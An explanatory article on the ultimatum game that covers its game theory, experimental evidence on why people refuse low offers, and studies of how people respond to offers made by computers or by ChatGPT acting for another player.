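# Refusing Unfair Ultimatum Offers: What Costly Rejection Shows About Human Dispositions, and Whether AI Agents Share Them

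## What is an ultimatum offer, and why is refusing one a puzzle?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game that economists and psychologists use in laboratory experiments. An experimenter provides a sum of money, say 10 euros, and one player, the proposer, offers a share of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The players are usually strangers who play only once, and both know the rules beforehand.

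People often refuse low offers. A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 gives up a euro and has no later round in which to win it back. Economists commonly model bargainers as people who prefer more money to less, and on that model nobody would refuse such an offer.

The game theorist John Harsanyi described games of this kind in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (1961). Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). According to Güth and Kocher's *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013), the experiment grew out of a grant of 1,000 German marks that Werner Güth received at a workshop in 1977.

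### What players who want only money would do

The proposer offers the responder a share y of a sum p and keeps the remainder x, so x + y = p. The variable δ is 1 if the responder accepts and 0 if she refuses, so the proposer earns δx and the responder earns δy. The sum is the same however the players divide it, so only a refusal can waste money.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Suppose offers come in whole euros and the proposer offers 1. Accepting brings the responder 1 euro and refusing brings her nothing, so if she wants money she accepts. The same is true of any larger offer. The proposer can predict this, so to keep as much as he can, he offers 1 euro and keeps 9.

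An offer of 0 is a special case because the responder gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, so she has no reason to prefer either answer. The theory therefore allows two outcomes: the proposer offers 0 and she accepts, or he offers 1 because she would refuse 0. In both cases he keeps all or nearly all of the money.

The argument assumes that the responder is greedy and that the proposer is sure of it. Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, describes a student in Jerusalem who had followed the reasoning perfectly and complained to him while he was paying out the earnings, "I did not earn any money because all the other players are stupid!" The student wanted Zamir to stop the experiment and explain the game to them. Zamir comments that the one player with a textbook notion of rationality had also done worst.

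### An equal split held up by a threat

Besides backward induction, we can find a stable outcome by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of plans such that neither player gains by changing only their own plan. A plan has to cover every situation that could arise, including offers the proposer never makes.

An equal split is a Nash equilibrium if the proposer plans to offer 5 euros and the responder plans to accept 5 or more and refuse anything less, because neither can gain by changing plans alone. If he offers 4 instead, she refuses and he gets nothing. If he offers 6, she accepts and he keeps 4 instead of 5. When he offers 5, no other plan would bring her more than 5.

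Zamir shows that the same reasoning works for any amount up to the whole sum, as long as the proposer offers exactly that amount and the responder refuses anything smaller. Every possible division of the 10 euros, from almost all for the proposer to all for the responder, is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome. This makes Nash equilibrium close to useless for predicting the division, so game theorists looked for a stricter test.

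Reinhard Selten supplied one with the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be the best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The responder's plan to refuse anything under 5 fails this test, because after an offer of 1 she would refuse and get 0 when she could accept and get 1. The equilibrium built on her plan is therefore not subgame perfect, even though the proposer never offers 1 in it. Selten's test rules out equilibria that depend on threats the threatener would not want to carry out, which leaves the two lopsided outcomes found above.

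A second argument leads to the same conclusion. A responder who refuses only 0 earns the same as one who refuses anything under 5 when the offer is 5 or more, and earns more when the offer is 1 to 4. If we rule out plans like the stricter one, which never earn more than an alternative and sometimes earn less, the proposer again needs to offer no more than 1.

Zamir objects to calling this "the prediction of game theory". He thinks neither Nash nor Selten would have said so. The experiments contradict a narrower premise, that a rational person always takes some money over none, and the lopsided split that follows from it. Güth and Kocher similarly argue that refusals of positive offers refute the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but leave open a broader rationality that allows for emotions and concern about what others get.

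The threat equilibrium does not remove the puzzle, because in it the proposer offers 5, the responder accepts, and no one refuses. Real responders do refuse, which neither equilibrium allows for. Zamir suggests that any equilibrium here must belong to a larger game, with a whole population of proposers and responders. In such a game, responders might differ in the lowest offer they will accept, and if proposers could not tell them apart, some proposers would offer too little. But this would explain only why low offers reach people who refuse them, not why such people exist when each refusal costs them money.

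Concern for the common good doesn't explain refusal either. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Someone who cooperates in that game at least increases the players' total earnings. Güth and Kocher point out that a responder who refuses an offer instead "burns" money, both her own and the proposer's.

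### The proposer's offer is a commitment too

Like the responder, the proposer makes a threat, which is "take it or leave it." Suppose the responder refuses 1 euro out of 10 and the two could keep bargaining. The proposer would gladly offer 2, since keeping 8 is better than getting nothing, and she knows this, so she would have good reason to hold out. He would therefore prefer to drop his threat once she refuses, but he can't, because the experimenter's rules end the game there.

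Harsanyi defined the ultimatum game as one in which a bargainer can bind himself in advance, on pain of a heavy penalty, to insist on a stated demand. He concluded that such a bargainer should bind himself to the largest demand open to him. A restriction on one's own later choices that others can learn of and must take into account is a commitment. In the laboratory version, the commitment covers only a single offer and takes effect only when the responder hears it. Until then, the proposer is free to choose any number, based on how he expects the responder to react.

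The responder would profit from the same device. If something bound her to refuse anything under 9 euros, and the proposer knew it, he would do best to offer 9 and keep 1. The two players' threats have the same form, and carrying out either one hurts the player who made it. But the rules enforce his threat, while she must choose to carry out hers. She must also see the offer to do so. Güth and Kocher describe a variant, the Yes-No game, in which she must accept or refuse without seeing the offer. She cannot then refuse only low offers, so as long as every offer is worth something she should always accept, and the proposer should offer the minimum.

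### One refusal and a standing disposition

The rules do not hold the responder to her threat to refuse, so something about her would have to. A refusal disposition is a standing tendency to turn down offers below some level, even when accepting would pay more at that moment. It can work like a commitment if proposers know or can guess that she has it.

Refusing an offer and being disposed to refuse have different consequences, so anyone asking whether refusal is sensible needs to specify which they mean. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, work through the same 10-euro example. A responder who refuses 1 euro loses 1 euro, and if she would have accepted 2, the proposer loses the 8 he could have kept. Now suppose proposers know what each responder will accept. A proposer who cares only about money offers 1 euro to a responder who takes anything and 4 euros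 to one who refuses anything less. In terms of evolutionary fitness, each refusal is bad for the refuser, but being the type that refuses can be good for her if proposers can find out the least she will accept.

A single refusal in a laboratory does not establish a disposition. The responder may have carelessly misread the screen, since a mistake would cost her only a euro. She may have been in a bad mood, or half believed that she would meet the proposer again. To distinguish a lasting tendency from these explanations, an experimenter can test whether she behaves consistently across cases, whether she cares who gains from the offer, and whether she still refuses when refusing achieves nothing.

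Consistency is the easiest to check. The same person should refuse offers below roughly the same level with a new partner, on another day and with a different sum at stake. The experimenter wants to know her minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share she would accept. The term applies only if a person who accepts 3 euros would also accept any larger offer. Güth and Kocher report that most responders behave this way, though a few also refuse offers of more than half.

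Experimenters can find out what a responder would accept in two ways. With the direct-response method, she sees the actual offer and accepts or rejects it, which yields one act. With the strategy method, she states a policy by saying which of the possible offers she would accept before she learns the actual one. The experimenter then applies her policy to the actual offer. If the sum is 10 euros, she might mark each offer from 0 to 10 as acceptable or not, or simply name her minimum.

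The strategy method goes back to Selten, who had people play a game in the ordinary way, then write out a complete strategy, discuss it with the experimenters and revise it (Brandts and Charness, 2011, *The strategy versus the direct-response method*). Present-day versions usually only ask people how they would respond to each possible move. Their main advantage is that they produce more data from the same number of participants. In one experiment Brandts and Charness describe, only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on to the second player, so direct response would have produced five observations instead of the strategy method's 66. Low ultimatum offers raise the same difficulty because few proposers make them, and experimental economists do not allow themselves to present invented offers as real.

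In theory, the two methods should give the same answers. A responder who hands in a minimum of 5 is committed to it, because the experimenter will enforce it, but the proposer does not see it before he chooses, so it cannot raise his offer. If she wants only money, she should still write down 1. But Brandts and Charness cite the economist Alvin Roth's point that people think differently about a situation when they must plan for every possible outcome than when they face the one that has occurred. A list records a responder's general rule, but perhaps a calmer one than she would follow with an actual offer in front of her.

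### Changing who gains and what refusal does

The remaining two checks require changing the game itself. To test whether it matters who gains, an experimenter keeps the responder's share at 1 euro and varies who receives the other 9 euros, or who or what chose the split. A responder who rejects 1 euro in every case may consider the sum too small to bother with. If she rejects it only when a person has given himself the other 9 euros, her refusal is directed at that person.

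To learn whether a responder still refuses when refusing achieves nothing, experimenters remove the effects of refusal one at a time. In the dictator game, she cannot refuse, and the proposer's split takes effect. In the impunity game, she can refuse, but she loses her share while the proposer keeps his. The private impunity game is the same, except that the proposer never learns that she refused. The table shows what happens in each game when the proposer offers 1 euro out of 10.

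| Game | If she accepts (proposer, responder) | If she refuses (proposer, responder) | Does the proposer learn of a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Dictator | 9, 1 (she has no choice) | not possible | – |
| Impunity | 9, 1 | 9, 0 | yes |
| Private impunity | 9, 1 | 9, 0 | no |

Güth and Kocher describe a family of such games with two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. If the responder refuses, the proposer still gets a fraction α of his share x, and she gets a fraction β of her share y. The ultimatum game has α = β = 0, and the impunity game has α = 1 and β = 0. Refusing costs the proposer (1 − α)x and the responder (1 − β)y, so his loss divided by hers measures how efficiently she can punish him. In the ultimatum game this ratio is x/y. Each euro she gives up costs him nine euros at a split of 9 to 1 but only one and a half at 6 to 4, so punishment is most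 efficient when the offer is lowest. In the impunity game the ratio is zero at every split.

Players who care only about their own money should behave almost identically in all four games. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, note that a self-interested responder accepts any positive offer with or without a veto, so a self-interested proposer offers the minimum in both the ultimatum and impunity games. For the proposer, the private impunity game is equivalent to the dictator game, because the responder's choice neither affects his payoff nor becomes known to him. Fear of refusal therefore cannot explain anything he gives there. They also suggest that many labour negotiations resemble the impunity game, since the employer stays in control whatever the employee answers, while collective bargaining is closer to the ultimatum game.

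When a responder refuses a 9-to-1 split in the ultimatum game, the gap between the two players falls from 8 euros to zero. In either impunity game, the same refusal widens the gap to 9 euros. A responder who refuses there cannot be trying to reduce the inequality or punish the proposer, and in the private version she cannot be trying to send him a message either.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, use the contrast to separate two accounts of refusal. On the first, people refuse because they want the outcome that refusal brings about. On the second, anger overrides the calculation, and evolution may have favoured such anger because it works as a commitment that induces others to treat the angry person fairly. Persistent refusal in the impunity game would support the second account. Its absence would count against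 anger as the cause, but not against a standing disposition to refuse, which may well lapse where refusal has no effect on anyone else.

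## How often do people refuse low offers?

In most laboratory experiments, responders accept almost every offer of 40% to 50% of the sum, and most refuse offers of 20% or less. How steeply refusals rise as offers fall from 40% to 20% depends on who is playing, how much money is at stake and how the experimenter asks for an answer.

### The first experiment and later averages

In 1982, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 21 pairs of players divide sums of between 4 and 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered an equal split. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

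Twenty-one pairs are too few to show how refusal varies with the offer. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. Each result is the average for one group of players in one place. They included only standard two-player games played for real money, and left out experiments where groups made the decisions or proposers had only a few splits to choose from. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders refused 16.2% of offers. The median sum to be split was 10 dollars, and 28 of the 75 results came from the United States.

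The figure of 16% greatly understates how willing people are to refuse a low offer, because it covers only the offers that proposers made, and most of those were generous. Suppose every responder would refuse anything under 4 euros out of 10. If nine proposers offer 5 euros and one offers 2, the refusal rate is 10%. If nine offer 2 and one offers 5, the same responders refuse 90% of the offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues allowed for this by including the average share offered in their statistical analysis. But the papers they collected usually reported only averages, so they could not work out how often responders refused an offer of a given size.

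A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, covers 96 results from 29 countries, but it analyses offers, not refusals. According to its summary of earlier research, the average offer is about 40% of the total, and most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

### What responders do at each size of offer

Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls as offers shrink and drops quickly towards zero below 20%. They also point out that mistakes could explain some refusals of small offers, since mistakenly refusing one costs the player little, but not the high refusal rates for unfair but substantial offers.

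Akdeniz and van Veelen formally tested whether mistakes could explain refusals. They pooled individual answers from 11 direct-response experiments and expressed every offer as a share of the sum. Responders refused more than half of the offers of zero, and they also refused more often than they accepted over a range of low positive offers.

Both results are hard to explain if responders want only money. When offered zero, such a responder has no reason to prefer either answer, so she should accept about half the time. She should accept any positive offer more often than not, even if she is careless.

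Akdeniz and van Veelen model such a responder as making mistakes less often when they cost more. If the offer is a share x of the sum, she accepts it with probability e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1), where λ measures how reliably she picks the answer that pays more. With λ = 4, she accepts an offer of 20% about 69% of the time. A smaller λ brings that figure closer to 50%, but never below it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen then fitted a more flexible curve, in which the probability of acceptance is 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x))). If β₀ is zero, this is the model of the careless money-seeker. Their estimate of β₀ was significantly below zero (p < 0.001), so the fitted curve starts below one half at an offer of zero and passes one half only at a positive offer, −β₀/β₁. Careless players who wanted only money would not produce this curve. They conclude that responders weigh the money against the joy of rejecting an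 unfair offer or an aversion to accepting it.

### The lowest offer people will accept

With the strategy method, the refusal rate at any offer is the share of responders whose minimum acceptable offer is higher. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight such experiments and found that fewer people set their minimum below 25% of the sum than set it above 25% and up to 50%. So most of these responders would refuse an offer of 24%, since everyone who would accept it is in the smaller group.

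Some of the difference may come from responders choosing round numbers, since the upper band includes 50%. Even so, a minimum of zero was far from the most common answer. If refusals were only mistakes by people who wanted money, zero should be the most common minimum and each higher one should be rarer, because a lower minimum never earns less. The same result is evidence against evolutionary models in which refusing brings no benefit.

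The way an experimenter asks for the minimum also affects the result. In most of the eight experiments, responders named one number, and the experimenter rejected any lower offer. This format cannot record that someone would refuse an offer for being too generous. In the other three, responders answered separately for every possible offer, and some refused low offers, accepted middling ones and refused high ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen treated this as a genuine preference, not a mistake, and counted the lowest offer the person accepted as her minimum. They excluded people whose answers were less orderly.

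The strategy method may also make people refuse more often. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that it raises the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points over direct response for the same share offered. They take this as support for Güth and Tietz's earlier suggestion that the strategy method makes people give more weight to fairness.

The estimate rests on very little data, however. Only 12 of the 75 results (16%) came from the strategy method. Papers using it often report the average minimum but no refusal rate, which is why, according to Oosterbeek and colleagues, nine results lack a rate. If all nine came from strategy-method experiments, only three were left for the comparison. It would be unwise to subtract 13 points from a strategy-method figure to predict how often people would refuse an actual offer.

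On one point the direct-response and strategy-method data agree, which is that many people refuse offers well above zero.

### When more money is at stake

Turning down 1 euro costs little, so perhaps people refuse low offers only because they can afford to. Experimenters have tested this in low-wage countries, where they can offer sums that are large relative to local wages. Slonim and Roth (1998) did so in the Slovak Republic, Cameron (1999) in Indonesia, and Andersen and colleagues (2011) in north-east India.

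| Experiment | Sums to divide | Largest sum, in local pay |
|---|---|---|
| Slonim and Roth | 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns | about 25 hours |
| Cameron | 5,000, 40,000 and 200,000 rupiah | about three months |
| Andersen and colleagues | 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees | about 1,600 hours |

Before the Indian experiment, Oosterbeek and colleagues reported that studies of larger sums typically found fewer refusals but no significant change in the share offered. Their own analysis also links larger sums to fewer refusals, but they estimate that raising the sum by 48% from its average lowers refusals only as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point.

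Suppose a responder is offered 4 euros out of 10. If her share rises by one percentage point, she gets another 10 cents. If the sum rises by 48% and her share stays at 40%, she gets another 1.92 euros. By this estimate, the two changes would reduce the chance of a refusal equally. Responders evidently care about their share as well as the amount they get.

Andersen and colleagues ran the strongest test of the effect of stakes, in India, with a largest sum 1,000 times the smallest. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), which reuses their design, reports that among Andersen's 916 participants, proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew and responders refused low offers less often. Refusal rates approached zero at the highest stakes. Refusing 10% of 20,000 rupees meant giving up about 20 days' wages. Fu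 and colleagues (2007) had found the same pattern in Taiwan, though with much smaller sums.

Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to encourage low offers, because otherwise they might have seen too few to measure how responders react to them. They told proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. Presenting the game as one about money may have affected how people played, but they used the same wording at every stake level, so it cannot by itself explain why refusals fell as the sums grew.

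Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum games played for different sums. Larger sums made almost no difference to the share offered (0.02 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14), and the difference was hardly any bigger when the gap between the sums was wider. In dictator games, where the other player cannot refuse, larger sums slightly reduced giving. Larney and colleagues suggest that ultimatum proposers avoid the risk of a refusal when they have more to lose.

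They point out that their results do not show whether responders, too, behave the same way at high stakes. Responders may well become willing to accept smaller shares even if proposers do not offer them. The Indian experiment remains the best evidence on refusals at very high stakes, and it suggests that most people will accept a low offer if refusing it would cost them enough. Akdeniz and van Veelen left the largest sums in these three experiments out of their main analysis because researchers disagree about whether the size of the sum matters, so their figures describe games for small and moderate sums.

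How the players got their roles also matters. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles of proposer and responder. Hardly any pairs then split the sum equally, and responders typically got about a third, in line with proposers having paid about twice as much for their role. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith gave the proposer's role to people who had done better in a quiz, and this also weakened equal sharing. Responders therefore seem to judge whether an offer is low partly by whether the proposer has some claim to a larger share, although these results mainly concern how the players split the sum, not how often responders refused.

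### Practice, training and time to think

If people refuse low offers because they misunderstand the game, they should stop after playing it a few times. In the 1982 experiment, responders refused more offers in the second week. But the offers were also lower that week, so responders may have been applying the same standard to worse offers.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found no difference in refusal rates between first-time and experienced players when the share offered was held constant, though experienced proposers offered less. Drawing on a wide range of studies, Cooper and Dutcher (2011) found that experienced responders accept higher offers more readily and refuse lower ones more often. These two changes could cancel out in an average refusal rate, which would explain why Oosterbeek and colleagues saw no difference.

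Training in economics doesn't seem to make people less likely to refuse either. In 64% of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, most players studied economics or business, and their refusal rates did not differ systematically from those of other groups. Earlier experiments had given conflicting answers. Where a paper did not report what its participants studied, Oosterbeek and colleagues assumed that they came from the authors' own department.

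In several experiments, people accepted unfair offers more often when they had to wait between seeing an offer and answering it. Some refusals therefore seem to depend on a reaction that fades, so a refusal in the laboratory may not always reflect a settled policy.

People also refuse low offers when they decide in advance. Under the strategy method, responders write down the minimum they would accept before they see an offer, so they have no actual offer to be angry about, yet many set the minimum at a quarter of the sum or more. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that this method produces more refusals than direct response, whereas it should produce fewer if cooling off were all that mattered. Planning ahead may have a different effect from waiting because someone planning ahead has to decide what she thinks is fair in general, while someone who waits is considering a particular sum of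 money.

### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich countries. In 1991, Roth and colleagues had people in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo play an ultimatum game and a game resembling a market. Behaviour in the market game was similar in all four cities, so the researchers ruled out differences in language, currency or experimenter as the reason the ultimatum results varied. Ultimatum offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel.

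However, comparing one city per country is a weak way to compare countries. Buchan and colleagues later found that students in Tokyo made higher offers than students in Pennsylvania, the reverse of what Roth and colleagues had found. We cannot tell from such results whether Japanese and American players differ more than players from two American cities would.

Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by grouping their 75 results into regions. The shares that proposers offered did not differ significantly between regions, but refusal rates did, even after allowing for the offers responders received. Responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States, and Americans in the east refused more often than Americans in the west. National scores for acceptance of unequal power, respect for authority, trust and approval of competition did not predict how often responders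 refused, and neither did average income or income inequality.

The regions were crude because most countries had too few results to analyze separately. "Asia" combined Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea, so the finding that Asian responders refuse more often may not describe any of the four particularly well.

### Small-scale societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in all 15 small-scale societies they studied, including groups of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich (2004) reports more variation than earlier experiments with students had found, and links it to differences in how people deal with each other in everyday life.

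In some of these societies, people expected low offers and accepted them. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, 21 proposers each had the equivalent of 160 dollars to divide and offered 26% on average, far less than students usually offer. In Mongolia, responders almost always accepted very unequal splits. Proposers there knew this but still tended to offer an even split, so someone who saw only the offers would have wrongly expected responders to reject unequal ones.

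In societies where giving and receiving gifts affects a person's standing, proposers were more likely to offer a large share, and responders were more likely to refuse one, even though the players were anonymous. Henrich and colleagues suggested that people brought their everyday rules about gifts into the game. A large gift from a stranger may put the receiver in a position she would rather avoid. On this reading, some refusals are not reactions to low offers.

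Responders elsewhere occasionally refuse offers above half too, but experimenters who use direct response rarely see this because few proposers offer that much. Bahry and Wilson (2006) instead asked participants about every possible offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed for people who refuse both low and high offers in three experiments, including this one.

Henrich and colleagues (2006) compared responders in 15 populations by calculating which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given how often people there refused each amount. This income-maximising offer is higher where more people refuse low offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that it was relatively high among students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri, the only two Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations in the comparison, and lower overall in the other 13. Most data on refusals come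 from students in rich countries, so the usual figures may overstate how often people in general refuse low offers.

*Social preferences across different populations* gives similar evidence from offers. It compares the 96 ultimatum results with 144 results from dictator games. In richer countries, proposers offer clearly more when the other player can refuse. The less developed the country, the weaker the evidence of any difference. If proposers judge their responders correctly, fear of refusal plays a smaller part in what people offer in less developed countries.

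Larney and colleagues conclude from the cross-cultural research that no society studied so far, including those with the lowest offers, fits the prediction for players who want only money, which is that proposers offer almost nothing and responders accept it. But the share that people think worth refusing varies so much that an offer of 25% could be an insult in one place and ordinary in another.

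## Do people refuse when the offer comes from a computer, a lottery or someone with no choice?

A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 may object to the small share or to the person who chose it. To tell the two apart, experimenters keep the amounts the same but change how the split is chosen, for example by drawing it at random or leaving the proposer no fairer split to offer.

Croson and Konow (2007), in *Double Standards*, explain the logic with an offer of 3 dollars out of 10. Suppose a responder refuses this offer when the proposer has chosen the split. If her motive is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes whoever caused them, she should also refuse the same 3 dollars from a random draw, since the other player would still get 7. If she accepts the random offer, her motive looks more like negative reciprocity, a willingness to pay to harm someone who has treated her badly.

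### Splits that nobody chose

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) compared splits from a person who stood to gain, a neutral third party and a random device. In *Social Intelligence in Games*, Gigerenzer and McElreath (2003) report that Blount's responders refused low offers from other people, as responders usually do, but very rarely refused them from a computer that picked offers at random. They conclude that a low offer makes people angry because of the intention behind it.

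There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) point out in *When Fairness Matters* that Blount's samples were small and her participants did not play for real money. Second, a random draw removes the intention but can also make the procedure seem fair. The economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets the only treat. The child who loses had the same chance as the other. A responder who accepts 1 euro from a lottery may likewise think the procedure was fair, since she could have drawn the 9. If so, she is not accepting merely because there is nobody to blame. By contrast, people tend to object when someone picks an unequal split arbitrarily, even a third party with nothing to gain.

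Harvey and colleagues ran a much larger test with real money. They asked 27 students at a university near Chicago how they would split 10, 20 and 50 dollars, then phoned registered voters in Georgia, 532 of whom each responded to one of these offers. They told half of the responders that the proposer had chosen the split, and the other half that researchers had assigned it to the pair. Both statements were true, because the researchers had collected real proposals and then assigned them to pairs. About half of the offers were equal, and the rest gave the responder 2 dollars out of 10, 5 out of 20 or 10 out of 50.

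Responders refused unequal splits more often than equal ones, at a cost to themselves, even when the proposer had no say in the split. The chance that a responder accepted an offer averaged about 72%, and it fell by about 10 percentage points for every 10 points the offer was below half.

Among White responders, whether the proposer had chosen the offer made no statistically significant difference. When the proposer's name suggested that he was also White, they accepted unequal offers 16 percentage points less often if he had chosen them. But only 132 pairs were of this kind, spread over equal and unequal offers and both explanations, so each side of the comparison had about 33 people. With so few, a 16-point gap can easily arise by chance. The experiment makes a very large effect of intention unlikely for this group, but a modest one is still possible.

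Black responders did react to the proposer's intentions, but mainly to good ones. They were about 25 points more likely to accept a nearly equal split if the proposer had chosen it than if the researchers had assigned it, and this advantage shrank quickly as offers became less equal. Harvey and colleagues suggest that people who often experience unequal treatment may pay closer attention to how a split came about, or may value an intentionally equal offer as a sign of how others will treat them later. Either way, these responders were rewarding fairness more than punishing greed, which experiments with only low offers would miss.

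### What else the proposer could have offered

In *Reasons for Conflict*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept a human proposer who gained from the split. He could always keep 8 and offer 2, and the researchers varied only his one other option.

If the other option was an equal split of 5 and 5, a proposer who picked 8 and 2 had passed up a fair offer. If the other option gave the responder even less, the proposer had picked the kinder of the two. The responder faced the same sums in both cases, so someone who cared only about the final split should have given the same answer. According to Croson and Konow's summary, however, responders were more likely to refuse an unequal offer when the proposer could have made a more equal one than when the proposer could only have made a more unequal one.

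This experiment provides cleaner evidence than a lottery can. The proposer is a person in every version, he gains the same amount, and nobody draws lots, so a taste for fair procedures cannot explain the difference. Gigerenzer and McElreath consider it convincing evidence against theories in which only the distribution of money matters, such as those in Fehr and Schmidt (1999) and Bolton and Ockenfels (2000). They are also impatient with economists for needing the experiment, since psychologists had long known that children of about five or six distinguish intended harm from unavoidable harm, and many courts punish the two differently.

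The proposer's alternative affected how often people refused, but some responders still refused an offer of 2 when the alternative was worse. This shows that intentions matter, but not that they are the only thing that matters.

Other experiments suggest that responders make allowances for a proposer who does not know how much they will get. In one by Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), described by Güth and Kocher, proposers could remain ignorant of the responder's payoff. Responders accepted almost every offer, so proposers earned more by not knowing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, cite an experiment in which people refused more often when they had read that their partner was selfish, and another in which people refused members of their own group more often than outsiders, perhaps because they expected better from their own group.

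In an ultimatum game, a responder can punish only by giving up her own money, and she can reward generosity only by accepting. Croson and Konow therefore designed an experiment in which punishing and rewarding are equally easy. First, either a player or a random draw divided 10 dollars between that player and another. Then someone divided a further 20 dollars between the same two people, who had not been expecting a second round. In some groups this was the recipient from the first round, and in others it was an outsider who earned 20 dollars whatever she decided.

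The outsiders rewarded first players who had been kind and punished those who had been unkind. The recipients punished unkindness but did not reward kindness, and they reacted less strongly than the outsiders. Croson and Konow attributed the difference to self-interest, because the recipients kept whatever they did not give away. They also found that people considered both the earlier distribution and the intention behind it. If self-interest weakens people's reactions even when they are the injured party, the number of responders who refuse an offer may understate how many resent it.

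### Computers that gain nothing

In many experiments, a computer takes the proposer's place, but computers can do so in several ways. Refusing means something different in each.

| Where the offer comes from | Who loses the larger share if she refuses? | Could refusing change later offers? |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw between two people | the other player | no |
| A fixed program that earns nothing | nobody | no |
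| A program acting for a person | that person | not by itself |
| A program that learns from her answers | nobody, or whoever the program works for | yes |

When a fixed program replaces a person, nobody has chosen the split out of greed, and nobody else loses money if the responder refuses, because the remaining 9 euros stay with the experimenter. The responder has no one to punish and no richer partner to envy. If refusals fall, the experiment cannot show whether the wish to punish or envy was behind refusals of human offers.

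In the best-known comparison, by Sanfey and colleagues (2003), participants accepted unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues list three later studies with the same result, by van 't Wout and colleagues (2006), Moretti and di Pellegrino (2010), and Chen, Zhao and Lai (2018). Many psychologists now treat the finding as settled. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, write that the usual pattern of refusals appears only when responders believe they are playing against another human.

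People don't always refuse unfair offers less often when they come from a computer. Torta and colleagues (2013) found that people refused unfair offers from a computer more often than those from a person or a robot. Treiman and colleagues found hardly any difference between offers from an AI system and offers from a person in two online experiments, with 213 and 335 participants. Each participant received 12 offers from each source, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. The difference in acceptance just missed statistical significance in the first experiment (p = 0.051) and was far from significant in the second (p = 0.52).

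### Do players believe that the partner is a machine?

These mixed results may be due more to how experimenters present the partner than to what people care about. In Moretti and di Pellegrino's experiment, an actor sat across from the participant. Treiman and colleagues showed only an anonymous silhouette or an icon, for two seconds before each offer. They suggest that this may not have provoked the anger that a visible human partner does, and that people playing online may be less motivated than people in a laboratory. They also drew both partners' offers from the same range of amounts, so the AI's offers would not have reminded participants that they were playing an AI.

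Participants can also doubt that a human partner is real. Gröndal and colleagues told their participants that the offers came from 30 other players, and added a message to each offer, such as "come on, loser!!!" for an unfair one. The players did not exist, and a participant who suspects this will treat the "human" offers as coming from a computer.

In either case, people give similar answers to both partners, and the measured difference shrinks. An experiment that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that people don't care who makes the offer. The same problem may affect the telephone experiment. Harvey and colleagues found that responders had worked out the proposer's race from his name in over 60% of cases. The rest had missed it, so some responders probably also missed the single sentence about who had chosen the split.

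Doubt and forgetfulness would make a real difference harder to detect, so they do not undermine the studies that found people more lenient towards computers. Nor would they lead people to refuse a computer more often than a person, as Torta and colleagues found. Treiman and colleagues report Torta's own explanation, that the experiment put little emphasis on the nature of the partners, but that would explain a smaller effect and hardly a reversed one.

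### Programs that act for someone else

A program can also make offers on behalf of a person who receives the proposer's share. Refusing then costs that person money, as in an ordinary ultimatum game, but the person may not have chosen the split.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games online, including the ultimatum game. In every pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. In some groups it took over that player's decision at random half of the time, and in others the player chose whether to hand the decision over. The player received the earnings either way. In groups where the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, the other player gave two answers, one for facing a person and one for facing ChatGPT.

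Responders set an average minimum of 4.17 for offers from ChatGPT and 4.12 for offers from a person. Proposers in the same experiment offered another person 4.81 on average. The 0.05 difference between the two minimums is statistically significant (p = 0.027), and Dvorak and colleagues interpret it as willingness to uphold a fairness norm at a personal cost. But it is only about a thirtieth of the typical variation between individuals. It is more striking that responders demanded about the same from ChatGPT as from the person who would keep the money.

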